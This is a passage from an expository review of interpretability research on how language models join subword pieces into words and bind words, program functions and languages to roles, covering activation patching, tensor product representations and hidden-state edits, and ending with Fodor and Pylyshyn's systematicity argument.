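Across the 6,409 pairs that share the last piece, s averaged 0.44 in the failed runs and 0.91 in the successful runs. Copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the average in the failed runs to 0.69, which closes 53 per cent of the gap.

The two components can be separated because the words in each pair share a piece. "Poor" and "error" both end in "or", so any difference between the runs at that piece must come through attention. "Folder" and "food" both start with "fo", so attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs, and copying attention's output should change little. The table shows how much of the gap each patch closed.

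| Output copied at the last piece | Last piece shared | First piece shared |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | 53% | 1% |
| Feed-forward network | 28% (layer 2, its highest) | 53% (layer 1) |

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention in layer 1 carries a signal from the earlier piece and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the first step is very good. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 per cent of the gap. On a measure that works for both cases, patching the attention output closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for pairs of ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat". After the patch, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the successful run's whole word in 27.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.5 per cent.

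The evidence for the second step is less direct. "Lder" and "od" are different pieces, so the feed-forward output would differ between the runs even if it carried information only about the last piece. Two other results support the claim that the feed-forward output combines the pieces. The 28 per cent effect occurred in pairs with the same last piece, so the output must also depend on the earlier one. And when Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 feed-forward output to zero, the canonicity of successful splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78, which is still well above the level of a failed split, so other components must contribute too.

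Most of the attention signal comes from three attention heads, which together close 39 per cent of the gap. The signal does not contain the finished word. The vectors these heads write point only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053.

### Longer words and an early sign of failure

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join, though not many more. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire hidden state of the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap. In Llama-2-7B, this happened by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help pass information along. When they replaced the hidden states of all the middle pieces with those from a failed run, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in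 five-piece words.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families, but at different depths. The six models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between tokens, reached the 80 per cent mark for two-piece words by layers 1 to 3. Five older models, which learn a separate vector for each position in the text, did not reach it until layers 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a third method, fell in between. Model size and training data do not explain the split. All five slower models use GPT-2's tokenizer, but so does GPT-J, which is in the faster group. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with rotary encoding can find the preceding piece more directly, but they have not tested this.

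If the pieces join this early, it should be possible to predict from early hidden states whether they will join successfully. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 states of the most successful fifth of splits and subtracted the average for the least successful fifth. They then scored other splits by how far their states lay in the direction of this difference. The score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. A direction computed from isolated words still gave 0.91 for words in sentences. In the other eleven models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

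These scores make the task look easier than it would be in practice, because they leave out the middle 60 per cent of splits. The probe may also rely partly on which piece comes last. If "n" and "d" usually fail to join, a predictor given only the last piece would also do well. Busigin and Pinter do not report that comparison.

### How model families differ

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found larger differences between families. They ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately, added the hidden states, and asked whether a single rotation W could turn such sums into the states of whole words:

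W · [h(first piece) + h(second piece)] ≈ h(word)

They fitted W on 2,745 English words and tested it on 687 others. A test counted as a success if the rotated sum was closer to the correct word than to any other. Their six models fell into three groups:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, addition worked well in all layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it worked in early layers but less well in later ones.
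- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it worked only moderately at the embeddings and almost immediately stopped working after that.

The base versions of the models showed the same pattern, so the differences arise before instruction tuning. The same groups appeared when Peng and colleagues used a probe to predict a word's length from the summed states.

Llama may still join the pieces despite this result. When the two pieces went through the model together, so that the second could draw on the first, their sums matched whole words well in Llama's middle layers. Running the pieces separately removes the attention step that Busigin and Pinter found to be essential. The test therefore measures whether a word's hidden state resembles the sum of its pieces run separately, and models may differ in this even if they all use attention and feed-forward networks in the same order. Peng and colleagues suspect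 that differences in training data explain the variation, but developers have not published enough detail to check.

### An inner lexicon

Busigin and Pinter's method needs a single token for comparison, so it can't be applied to words like "Colosseum" that are always split into pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, had already studied such words in Llama-2-7B. They took the hidden state of a word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a word, and asked the model to repeat that word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly for 64 per cent of words, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6 per cent of words, no layer's state produced the correct word.

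Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of known words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They also found that the model often corrects misspellings. When they added a typo to a single-token word, which usually split it into several tokens, the last token's hidden state still matched the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time in the best layers.

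They then gave the model new tokens for whole words, with vectors computed from the joined hidden states and refined by a short training run that left the original weights unchanged. On Arabic Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted the new tokens correctly 40.2 per cent of the time, while the original model had predicted the first piece of the same words correctly 41.3 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that models can use whole-word representations to predict text, although the test had them predict the next word of existing articles rather than write freely. In English, the expanded model often predicted a word's old first piece instead of its new token.

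In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that models build longer words in stages. The name "Layla", for example, is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode "Lay" at the second token in the first layer, and "Layla" at the third token in the fifth layer. They saw this pattern in several languages, including Gujarati, and describe the model's inner lexicon as compositional. But "Lay" is not a meaningful part of "Layla", so these intermediate units reflect the order of the tokens more than the structure of the word.

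Researchers disagree about how the model forms the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward networks retrieve it from memory. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. Removing the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name lowered accuracy to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed the same number at random. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the layer 1 feed-forward output up or down. This objection is weak because scaling a retrieved vector would also change the result smoothly. The two accounts may be similar, since Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", with each word built from several stored vectors.

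### What happens to the pieces

If the last piece comes to represent the whole word, it may stop representing the piece itself. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tests this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers trained linear probes to identify a token and the tokens just before it from that token's hidden state. For most tokens, the probes stayed accurate through the early layers, but accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words such as "northeastern" (split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern"). They call this effect token erasure.

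They also tried to use erasure to find the boundaries of words. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe on token t gives to the correct token i places away. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at q, the erasure score is:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

For each token in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before it. A loss of information about one of those earlier tokens raises the score if that token belongs to the sequence and lowers it if not. "Calgary" is split into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" therefore scores lower if information about "Cal" is also lost, which favours the full name.

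This worked poorly as a method of segmentation. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9 per cent were words or names. It missed about 98 per cent of the multi-token words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or names. The others included phrases such as "gold medalists" and fragments such as "its population was".

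Erasure also need not mean the information is gone, since the model may have stored it in a form these probes miss. Datta and colleagues recovered letter counts from a word's last token, so some information about the word's spelling must remain there.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can recover the pieces of a name from the hidden state of its last token. They trained a single vector that prompts the model to write out the name from that state. The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. When Microsoft's Phi-2 also had access to the original sentence, it reproduced 93 per cent. For random sequences of three tokens, it reproduced only 9 per cent from the hidden state alone and 19 per cent with the sentence. How often a name occurred in the training data mattered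 more than its number of tokens. The model therefore seems to rebuild the pieces from names learned in training.

### Asking about a word the model wrote

Suppose a model writes "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and is then asked which pieces it used. Erasure at "astern" does not change the hidden states of the first three pieces, and attention can still reach them.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified two groups of attention heads that language models use to copy text. The first group attends to the next token to be copied. The second attends to the end of the next word and carries the word's meaning. When the researchers disabled the first group in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. When asked to repeat a sentence, it gave a paraphrase instead. Llama-3-8B, with the same kind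 of heads disabled, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Disabling the second group damaged translation but not exact copying.

A model asked about a word it has just written could go back to the separate tokens and report what it wrote. If it relies on the joined word instead, it has to reconstruct the pieces, and may give the usual spelling even if it made a typo. It may also be unable to tell two splits of the same word apart, because a canonicity close to 1 means that both lead to nearly the same hidden state at the last piece. If the word is a single token, there are no earlier pieces to look back at, so the model depends on what it has learned about that token's spelling. These are predictions from experiments on supplied text, and none of the studies asked a model about the pieces of a word it had just written.

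Base models may also respond differently from post-trained models to unusually split text. Zheng and colleagues found that both recovered the meaning of such text but treated it as though it were misspelled. The base models then imitated the apparent misspellings and drifted into nonsense, while the post-trained models continued fluently. A model can therefore join the pieces well enough to recover their meaning, while the way they were split still affects what it writes.

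The results for English may not hold for other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) split prompts into tokens at random in 27 languages. Average scores fell by about 24 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 10 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces, where models depend most on joining the pieces.

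## Editing one part of a sentence or program inside the model

A model can join the pieces of a word by recognising a familiar sequence. Sentences are harder because the same words can be arranged in many ways, most of which were not in the model's training data. Two studies from 2026 propose equations for how hidden states combine the parts of a sentence or the features of a program. With such an equation, experimenters can remove one part from a hidden state, add another, and check whether the model's output changes to match. In the main experiments of both studies, they edit the hidden states of text they supplied and examine what the model writes next.

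### Binding words to positions

Adding up one vector per word loses the order of the words. McCoy and colleagues point out that order also matters outside language, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4.

One possible fix is to give every combination of a word and a position its own vector, with one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that natural language would need impractically many of these vectors. The scheme also would not capture what the combinations have in common, since nothing would connect "cats as subject" with "cats as object".

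In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a different solution, the tensor product representation. It has one vector for each filler and one for each role. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

For example, suppose that "spy" is [1, 2], "poet" is [3, 1], the subject role is [1, 0] and the object role is [1, 1]. Leaving out the verb, the two possible sentences get these tables (a slash separates the rows):

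| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spy helped the poet | 1 0 / 2 0 | 3 3 / 1 1 | 4 3 / 3 1 |
| The poet helped the spy | 3 0 / 1 0 | 1 1 / 2 2 | 4 1 / 3 2 |

Adding the two word vectors would give [4, 3] for both sentences, but the tables differ. A reader can also recover each word from the tables. To find the subject of the first sentence, the reader multiplies each row of its table by a vector whose product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0, in this case [1, −1]. This gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the result is [1, 2], the vector for "spy". This operation, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a combination of the others.

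Hidden states are lists of numbers rather than tables, and their sizes vary between models. The full formula therefore passes the sum through a linear map:

h ≈ W · (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, W stretches, rotates and resizes the result, and b is a constant vector. Individual numbers in the resulting hidden state may mean nothing by themselves, but the formula still implies that changing the subject from "spy" to "baker" must shift the hidden state by the same vector whatever the verb and object are. The design of a neural network does not guarantee this.

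If hidden states follow the formula, this also explains why linear probes can read words and positions from them, because unbinding is a linear operation. Zhang and McCoy computed probes directly from the fitted formula, and these worked about as well as trained probes.

### Replacing hidden states with the formula

McCoy and colleagues test the formula with a method called DISCOVER, which has three steps:

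1. The experimenters decide which roles to look for and divide each input into fillers and roles.
2. Training finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the model's real hidden states. The model itself does not change.
3. For new inputs, the experimenters replace the real hidden states with the formula's results, let the network continue, and count how often it still produces the right output.

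They first tried this on small networks trained to manipulate lists of letters. One type had to reverse a list, turning "Q M Z" into "Z M Q". When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the ten networks of this type produced the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time. When every letter had the same role, so the formula recorded only which letters were present, the results were poor.

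Two comparisons suggest that the formula doesn't fit just anything. Sorting letters alphabetically doesn't require their original order, and the orderless formula worked reasonably well for networks trained to do this. Extra parameters alone also don't produce a good fit. A scheme that defines each letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles, compared with 21 for a scheme that counts positions from both ends, but it did worse on every task that depends on order.

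McCoy and colleagues then fitted the formula to the hidden states of full stops in seven open language models from the Gemma, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. They passed the formula's results to the networks they had trained to reconstruct sentences from those states. The reconstructions were still perfect for simple subject-verb-object sentences, and were about as accurate as with the real hidden states for lists of three to five nouns.

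The fit is less complete than these results suggest. Zhang and McCoy found that, for sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", the formula explained over 60 per cent of the variation in full-stop states in three language models, and over 90 per cent in models designed to produce sentence vectors. The formula may therefore not capture a substantial part of a language model's state, even if that part isn't needed to reconstruct the sentence.

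McCoy and colleagues used sentences with more varied grammar to compare roles based on position in the word sequence with roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject". Roles based on position worked much better. They suspected that this was because the reconstructing network had to write the words in order, so they trained new networks to write out the sentence's grammatical tree instead. Position still worked best. The full-stop states seem to record mainly the linear order of the words, from which the reconstructing network can derive the tree.

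On these sentences, the reconstructing network was right 71 per cent of the time with real hidden states from the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent with the formula's imitations, although it had trained only on real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states follow the formula approximately and that the imitations are a cleaner version of the same structure. But the formula also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore information that the real state at a particular full stop has lost. Both explanations could be true. Because the network learned the structure from real states, they must contain it at least roughly.

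### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test whether a language model uses this structure itself, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b write the answers to six types of task:

- calculating expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
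- turning a statement into a question

In all 25 layers, they used the formula's output to replace the hidden states of every input token that differences between the prompts could affect. They left the shared instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer as usual. Its accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

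In the best formula, each token's state represents all the tokens so far. The role of each earlier word depends on both its own position and the position of the token whose state represents it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" has one role in the state of "poet", which it describes, and another in the state of "spy". Formulas in which each state represented only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS must combine information about several words in one state.

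Roles designed for the task, such as "adjective describing the object", did better than plain positions on all six tasks. This differs from the result for full stops, so other tokens may record more grammar. But the advantage was slight on the three grammar tasks, and the task-specific scheme also had more roles on every task except logic, where it had 1,772 compared with 1,956 for plain positions.

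The method's main limit is that the experimenters supply the roles. The formula can only learn vectors that help it imitate GPT-OSS, so it can't add structure that leaves no trace in the hidden states. But it can succeed with more detailed roles than the model uses. For example, a formula that counts positions from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left. The small loss of accuracy therefore shows that a formula of this type works, but not that GPT-OSS has exactly these roles.

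### Moving an adjective or a clause

Because the representation is a sum, we can change one part and leave the rest alone. To replace the poet in the earlier example with a baker, whose vector is [0, 2], we subtract the table for "poet as object" and add the table for "baker as object". The result is 1 0 / 4 2, and unbinding it gives the spy as subject and the baker as object.

McCoy and colleagues made the same kind of edit to GPT-OSS's real hidden states:

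edited state = original state − W · (old filler ⊗ old role) + W · (new filler ⊗ new role)

Such an edit can change every number in the hidden state. Unlike activation patching, it copies nothing from another run, so it tests the formula directly. An edit counted as successful if GPT-OSS gave the answer that would be correct for the changed input. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

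| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Change an element of a Python list | 99% |
| Change which Python function the program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

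For example, the arithmetic edit could change the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 to 8, and GPT-OSS should then answer −34 instead of −14. Changing a word or number is the easier case, because the model could succeed by looking up the new item where the old one was.

Moving a relative clause is more informative because it can also change a verb's form in the output. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The spies stopped the tourist who admired the poet" into the present tense. The correct answer is "The spies stop the tourist who admires the poet". If an edit attaches the clause to the spies, the answer should become "The spies who admire the poet stop the tourist". The input verb "admired" fits both singular and plural subjects, so the model has to choose between "admire" and "admires" using the new arrangement. The high success rate is good evidence that GPT-OSS uses the represented structure when it writes, rather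 than just copying words in a different order.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the states of the words they wanted to change, and not the traces of those words in other tokens' states. This worked almost as well as the full edit when they replaced one word with another, but success dropped substantially when they moved a word to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own states, and to spread information about its place in the structure over many tokens. This may be one reason why Aljaafari and colleagues did so much damage when they merged the hidden states of a phrase.

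The edits might still work by changing a word's place in the sequence rather than its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but between different roles:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

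In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If only the place mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. The table shows the range of success rates when each edit was used on its own sentence and on the other sentence in the pair.

| Task and type of sentence | Edit used on its own sentence | Edit used on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
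| Present tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passive, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Present tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

The edits clearly depend on grammatical role in sentences with prepositional phrases. In sentences with relative clauses, some edits worked on the wrong sentence about half the time, so linear position, or something correlated with it, probably contributes too.

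### Combinations left out of the fit

A formula with enough dimensions can fit well even if the model doesn't combine words and roles in a regular way, because the formula can learn what amounts to a separate vector for each pair, the scheme Zhang and McCoy considered implausible. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the fit without certain pairs. For example, they could fit the formula to sentences that have "scientist" in other roles but never as the subject, then test whether it produces the hidden state for a sentence whose subject is "scientist". It can do so only if the model's states combine the word and the role in a predictable way.

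To judge the results, they calculated the best score possible if the model stored every pair separately. Suppose that three letters in a list of six occupy positions that the fit has not covered. The formula could place the other three letters correctly, but it would have to guess how to arrange the remaining three in the three gaps. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is:

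best accuracy without regular binding = 1 / n!

This baseline is 50 per cent for two withheld pairs and about 4 per cent for four. It is strict because it assumes the formula always correctly identifies the leftover words.

McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two artificial networks whose structure they knew. One combined fillers and roles by the formula, and the other had an unrelated random vector for each pair. DISCOVER approximated both networks well when fitted to all the pairs. When they withheld some pairs, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second. Withholding pairs can therefore reveal a difference that fitting to all the pairs misses.

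In the seven language models, the formula scored well above the baseline for full-stop states, except in the first layer of some models. In GPT-OSS, it did so for five of the six tasks when several pairs were new, but not for arithmetic. In the arithmetic trials used to tune the method, the formula reached only 43 per cent with two withheld pairs, below the 50 per cent baseline. GPT-OSS may represent numbers less regularly than words, or the fit may have had too little data, since it lacked three of the ten digits in each position.

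The success for full stops depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. In the three models on which McCoy and colleagues tuned the penalty, accuracy on withheld pairs was 0 per cent without it and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. Without the penalty, nothing favours a regular solution over a separate vector for each pair, so the 0 per cent result is not evidence against regular structure. For the lists and GPT-OSS's tasks, they also tuned the penalty on different withheld pairs from those in the final test, so they didn't simply adjust it until the test succeeded.

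These findings seem to conflict with the many behavioural tests in which networks fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular representations only for combinations that appear in its training data. Their example is word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in the training data, its vector would have remained arbitrary and the relation would have failed, even though the other words still followed the pattern. Whether this also happens in language models is an open question, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from their formula and not from the models.

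It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond controlled inputs. McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, chose words that GPT-OSS stores as single tokens, and used only tasks that a short conventional program could solve. The method needs a list of roles, and there is no agreed list for a novel or a conversation. An earlier version learned the roles by itself, but in smaller networks. McCoy and colleagues regard the models as only approximately symbolic, partly because about one edit in ten failed.

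### Function, language and strategy in a program

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, applied a similar idea to programs that the model is about to write. They describe a program by three properties: its function (what it computes), the programming language, and the strategy, which in their experiments is either iteration (repeating steps in a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). If the model represents these separately, its internal state Z before it starts to write should be approximately a sum:

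Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy)

Z₀ is what all the tasks share. Simple addition is enough here because each property can fill only one role. Python can only be the language, and adding digits can only be the function. A sentence needs binding because a word like "spy" can be the subject or the object. The properties describe the whole program, so the experiments don't test whether the model represents individual lines or loops.

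To find where models store this information, Christensen and colleagues ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the task description, so it had to write the program using what it had stored at the prompt's closing tokens. They screened 26 models on 310 problems (31 tasks in each of 10 programming languages) and required every program to pass six tests. The most capable coding models kept much of their performance, so they must have carried the necessary information forward before they began to write.

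This state has limited capacity. When Christensen and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B up to ten additional instructions, it needed more closing tokens to store them. When the model could no longer return to the description, it was more likely to lose the instructions that mattered less to the computation.

The experiments used the three models that did best in the screening (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B), plus RWKV-7, a recurrent network. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, served as a control.

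To change one property, they compared prompts that differ only in that property. Suppose a prompt asks for a Rust function that adds the digits of a number, and the aim is to make the model multiply them instead. They computed the edit from prompts in the other languages:

edit = average over other languages of [Z(multiply digits) − Z(add digits)]

Subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common, including the language. Because no Rust prompt contributes to the edit, it can work only if the difference between the functions is similar across languages. Christensen and colleagues used such edits in three ways:

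- Transport replaces the function in a prompt that already specifies one. In the example, the model should still write Rust, but multiply the digits.
- Installation supplies a function to a prompt that doesn't specify one.
- Composition adds a function edit and a language edit to a prompt that specifies neither.

They used the same method to estimate and change both the language and the strategy. Each test of function and language had 36 trials, one for each combination of four tasks and nine languages. They left out Python as a target because the models write it by default, so including it would have inflated the scores.

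In all four capable models, edits estimated from other languages generally achieved most of the effect of edits estimated in the target language. Combining function and language edits also worked well, so a model could write, for example, a correct Haskell program for a prompt that named neither Haskell nor the task. Pythia showed no such effects, but a model that struggles to write correct code would fail in any case. As with the moved clauses in GPT-OSS, changing one represented part of the prompt changed the matching part of the output. A language edit affects the syntax of the whole program, including lines the model writes long after the edit. These edits changed the states of the prompt, not those of words or code the model had already written. Christensen and colleagues also edited the states of a program's tokens as the model wrote them, but only in a side experiment with another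 model, Mistral-Small-3.2.

Combining all three properties was much harder. One possible reason is that the strategy edits don't always separate cleanly from the language. When Christensen and colleagues took the state for iteration from Haskell prompts and added it to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote valid Java, but instead of using an ordinary loop, it reduced a stream of digits to a single value, which is closer to how a Haskell programmer would approach the task. They propose adding a term to the equation for each combination of strategy and language. If such terms matter, summing three separately estimated edits will often produce the wrong state.

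### How much carries over

The four tasks are to compute the sum of a number's digits, the product of the digits, the sum of their squares, or the count of even digits. These are so similar that an edit that moves between them might change only one operation and leave the rest of the program the same. The prompts used to compute the edits also described each task in exactly the same words as the prompts the edits were applied to, so an edit could carry some of the wording as well as the function. When Christensen and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, the edits still mostly worked, but less often.

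A harder experiment addresses both concerns. Christensen and colleagues tested four modifications of a function, such as doubling or squaring its result. They computed each edit from prompts whose base function, language and wording differed from those of the prompt they wanted to change. For example, they could compute the "square the result" edit from prompts about sums and apply it to a prompt about a product. The table shows how many of the 160 attempts per model produced a correct program.

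| Model | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 111 (69%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 (55%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 (44%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 (30%) |

Random edits of the same size, edits for the wrong modification, and unedited prompts never produced the target function. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program included the modification but applied it incorrectly. These models can therefore reuse part of a computation in a new context, but not reliably.

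The additive equation also seems to hold only locally. When Christensen and colleagues gradually moved Gemma-4-31B's state from one function to another, its programs switched abruptly from the old function to the new one, and more of them were invalid near the switch.

Models can also acquire the function from a single example program. Christensen and colleagues showed a model a program in one language, saved the state at the closing tokens, and inserted it into a prompt for a program in another language, with no example. The algorithms had invented names, and two of them were unusual calculations. Depending on the model, 93 to 100 per cent of the inserted states led to correct programs, compared with none without an inserted state. However, for the three transformers they used only states that had already proved sufficient when the example was hidden, which left 177 of 360 combinations for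 Qwen3.6-27B.

Models usually did not reproduce the example from an inserted state. When Gemma-4-31B had the example in its context and had to write the function in the same language, it repeated the program word for word in 39 of 40 cases. From an inserted state, it wrote a correct program in 32 cases, none identical to the example. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases from an inserted state, so its state preserves much more of the text.

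Averaging states over several example programs can preserve one part of an algorithm but lose another. An unusual algorithm named "kanex" adds 1 to each digit of a number before summing them, so 405 gives 12 instead of 9. When Christensen and colleagues inserted the average of Gemma-4-31B's states for kanex, the model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, without the step that adds 1. States from single examples usually preserved both steps.

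The results also depend on choosing models that store the task at the end of the prompt. In Mistral-Small-3.2, the same edits to the end of the prompt largely failed. That model may have no comparable representation, or it may keep the information at the description's tokens, where the edits don't reach it.

### Why the information moves to the end of the prompt

Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data to see when such a state develops. Each sequence combined one of three functions, which set the pattern of symbols, with one of eight languages, which set the tokens that could represent the symbols. Every function occurred in every language. They estimate that a shared representation, which stores each function once, needs about 20 dimensions, compared with about 200 for separate copies.

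One version of the network could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while the other had dense attention and could attend to the entire sequence so far. Both predicted the data with a loss less than 0.001 nats above the theoretical optimum. In the composition test, the prompt specified neither the function nor the language, and the experimenters added both edits to four blank tokens at the end. The network with short attention passed in 99 per cent of trials, and the one with dense attention passed in 9 per cent.

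The dense network's failure doesn't show that it mixes functions and languages together. It had stored almost nothing at the blank tokens because it could always attend to the earlier ones. Even with a prompt that specified the correct function and language, it passed only 8 per cent of the time once the experimenters blocked access to the description. By contrast, the network with short attention had to pass the information along before the description went out of reach.

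This may help explain why the capable coding models store a task where the edits can reach it, since the models that did best in the screening are recurrent or combine full attention with short-range or linear attention. Post-training may also contribute, because base models lost more performance when they lost access to the description. Christensen and colleagues note that the artificial experiment does not show that the same kind of data produced the representations in large models.

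## Which of these results would show understanding

Someone could accept every result so far and still deny that language models understand the structure of what they write. Whether that is reasonable depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers were already arguing about in the 1980s. Much of their argument applies to language models.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that infer A from "A & B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears there, it writes P. The second is a network in which activity in a unit that stands for "A & B" excites a unit that stands for "A". Both reach the right conclusion, but the expression on the tape contains the symbol "A", whereas the unit for "A & B" has no part that stands for A. A researcher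 may label the unit "A & B" in a diagram, but the label has no effect on how the network runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if its complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and if it processes those complex representations according to how their parts are arranged. The tape machine's rule works for any expression of the right form, however long, whereas the network needs a new connection for every inference. The theory that human thought is Classical is called the language of thought hypothesis because it treats mental representations as structured like sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

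Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for this theory starts from what they call systematicity, the fact that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Vocabulary is like that, because knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". They think the only available explanation for why people understand both sentences is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions.

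A neural network proposed as a theory of the mind therefore can't explain systematicity if its representations have no such parts. If they do, and its processing depends on them, the network merely implements a symbol system. An ordinary computer is also a network of components that excite one another, but knowing this tells us little about the program it runs.

Spreading a representation over many units doesn't avoid the dilemma, because the units need not stand for parts of the thought. Separate vectors for "John as subject" and "John as object" don't avoid it either, because nothing connects the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected that scheme for this reason before Zhang and McCoy did.

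Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is about theories of the human mind, and only its first half counts against language models. A model that implemented a symbol system would have the structure that they require for thought.

### Parts that a process can recover

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* set out in full the tensor product representation, an attempt to find a way between the two halves of the dilemma. Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) explained how this could be possible by distinguishing two ways in which a representation can have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole physically contains its parts, as "A & B" contains "A". In functional compositionality, the whole need not contain its parts, but there must be general and reliable processes for building it from them and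 recovering them from it.

His example uses a method of turning logical formulas into numbers that the logician Kurt Gödel invented. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the statement P has the number 5. The numbers become exponents of successive primes, so "not P" is:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The number 1944 can encode the sequence 3, 5, although neither digit appears in it. Its prime factors are three 2s and five 3s, so we can recover both parts and their order by counting the 2s first and then the 3s.

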